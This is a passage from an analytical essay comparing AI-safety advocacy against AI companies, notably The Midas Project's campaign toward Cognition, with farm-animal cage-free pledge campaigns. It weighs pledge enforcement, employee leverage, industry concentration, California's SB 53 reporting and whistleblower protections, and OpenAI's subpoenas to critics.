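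Tyler Johnston has drawn the comparison with animal campaigns most directly. He worked at The Humane League before he founded The Midas Project, and when he launched its first campaign, he argued that advocates could push AI companies into the kind of "race to the top" that the cage-free groups had created. He conceded in a footnote that it was unclear how many of the egg pledges companies would keep. That deserved more than a footnote, because companies had kept about a third of the 2025 pledges by February 2026. The egg campaigns are very good evidence that advocates can win pledges, but much weaker evidence that companies will keep them.

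The campaign asked Cognition, a start-up that makes an AI coding agent, to publish a policy on testing its product for dangers. Cognition instead released an acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may do with the product. In a later appeal for funds, Johnston wrote that he didn't think the campaign had been strong enough yet and that The Midas Project did not have a strong record on its main goals. One campaign by a group that had raised less than $25,000 is weak evidence. Still, as the egg record would suggest, Cognition gave the campaigners a less demanding document than they wanted.

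A commenter on Johnston's launch post doubted that the animal groups' methods would work on AI companies. He thought the groups had little influence over companies that sell to other businesses, and that AI companies worry less about their public image than about regulation and losing staff. Johnston replied that caterers, which sell to hospitals and universities, had been among the groups' greatest successes, and the commenter accepted that he had underestimated their success there.

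His point about staff still seems right, and it is one of the better reasons to expect more from AI developers than from food companies. Skilled researchers can leave for a rival and explain publicly why they left. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that his safety team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His statement didn't show that the company had broken its promise of computing power, but it gave the public a reason to ask whether it had. No egg buyer at Kroger or Chick-fil-A seems to have resigned and made a similar public complaint.

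The small number of AI developers also helps. Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) summarises research by Shane Hamilton of the University of York, who found that advocates gained leverage as the food industry became more concentrated. The market share of the four largest American food retailers rose from 13% in 1990 to 33%. Even so, the cage-free groups ended up with far more overdue pledges than they could pursue, whereas a few journalists, evaluators and campaigners can follow every leading AI developer all year.

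Governments also monitor AI developers. Under SB 53, large developers normally send California a summary every three months of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, though the public can't see it. Investors watch them too, but many probably have more to gain from an early release than from a pause.

The same few companies can also afford to fight their critics. The Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*, a podcast episode with Johnston, discusses the subpoenas OpenAI sent to nonprofit critics, including his group. Johnston was the group's only full-time employee when he appealed for funds.

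Employees who talk to outside evaluators also take a risk. SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not if they report it to an outside evaluator. This gap matters more after the disputed firings at OpenAI in October. Other California laws may protect conversations with evaluators, but an employee would need to be fairly confident of that before speaking.
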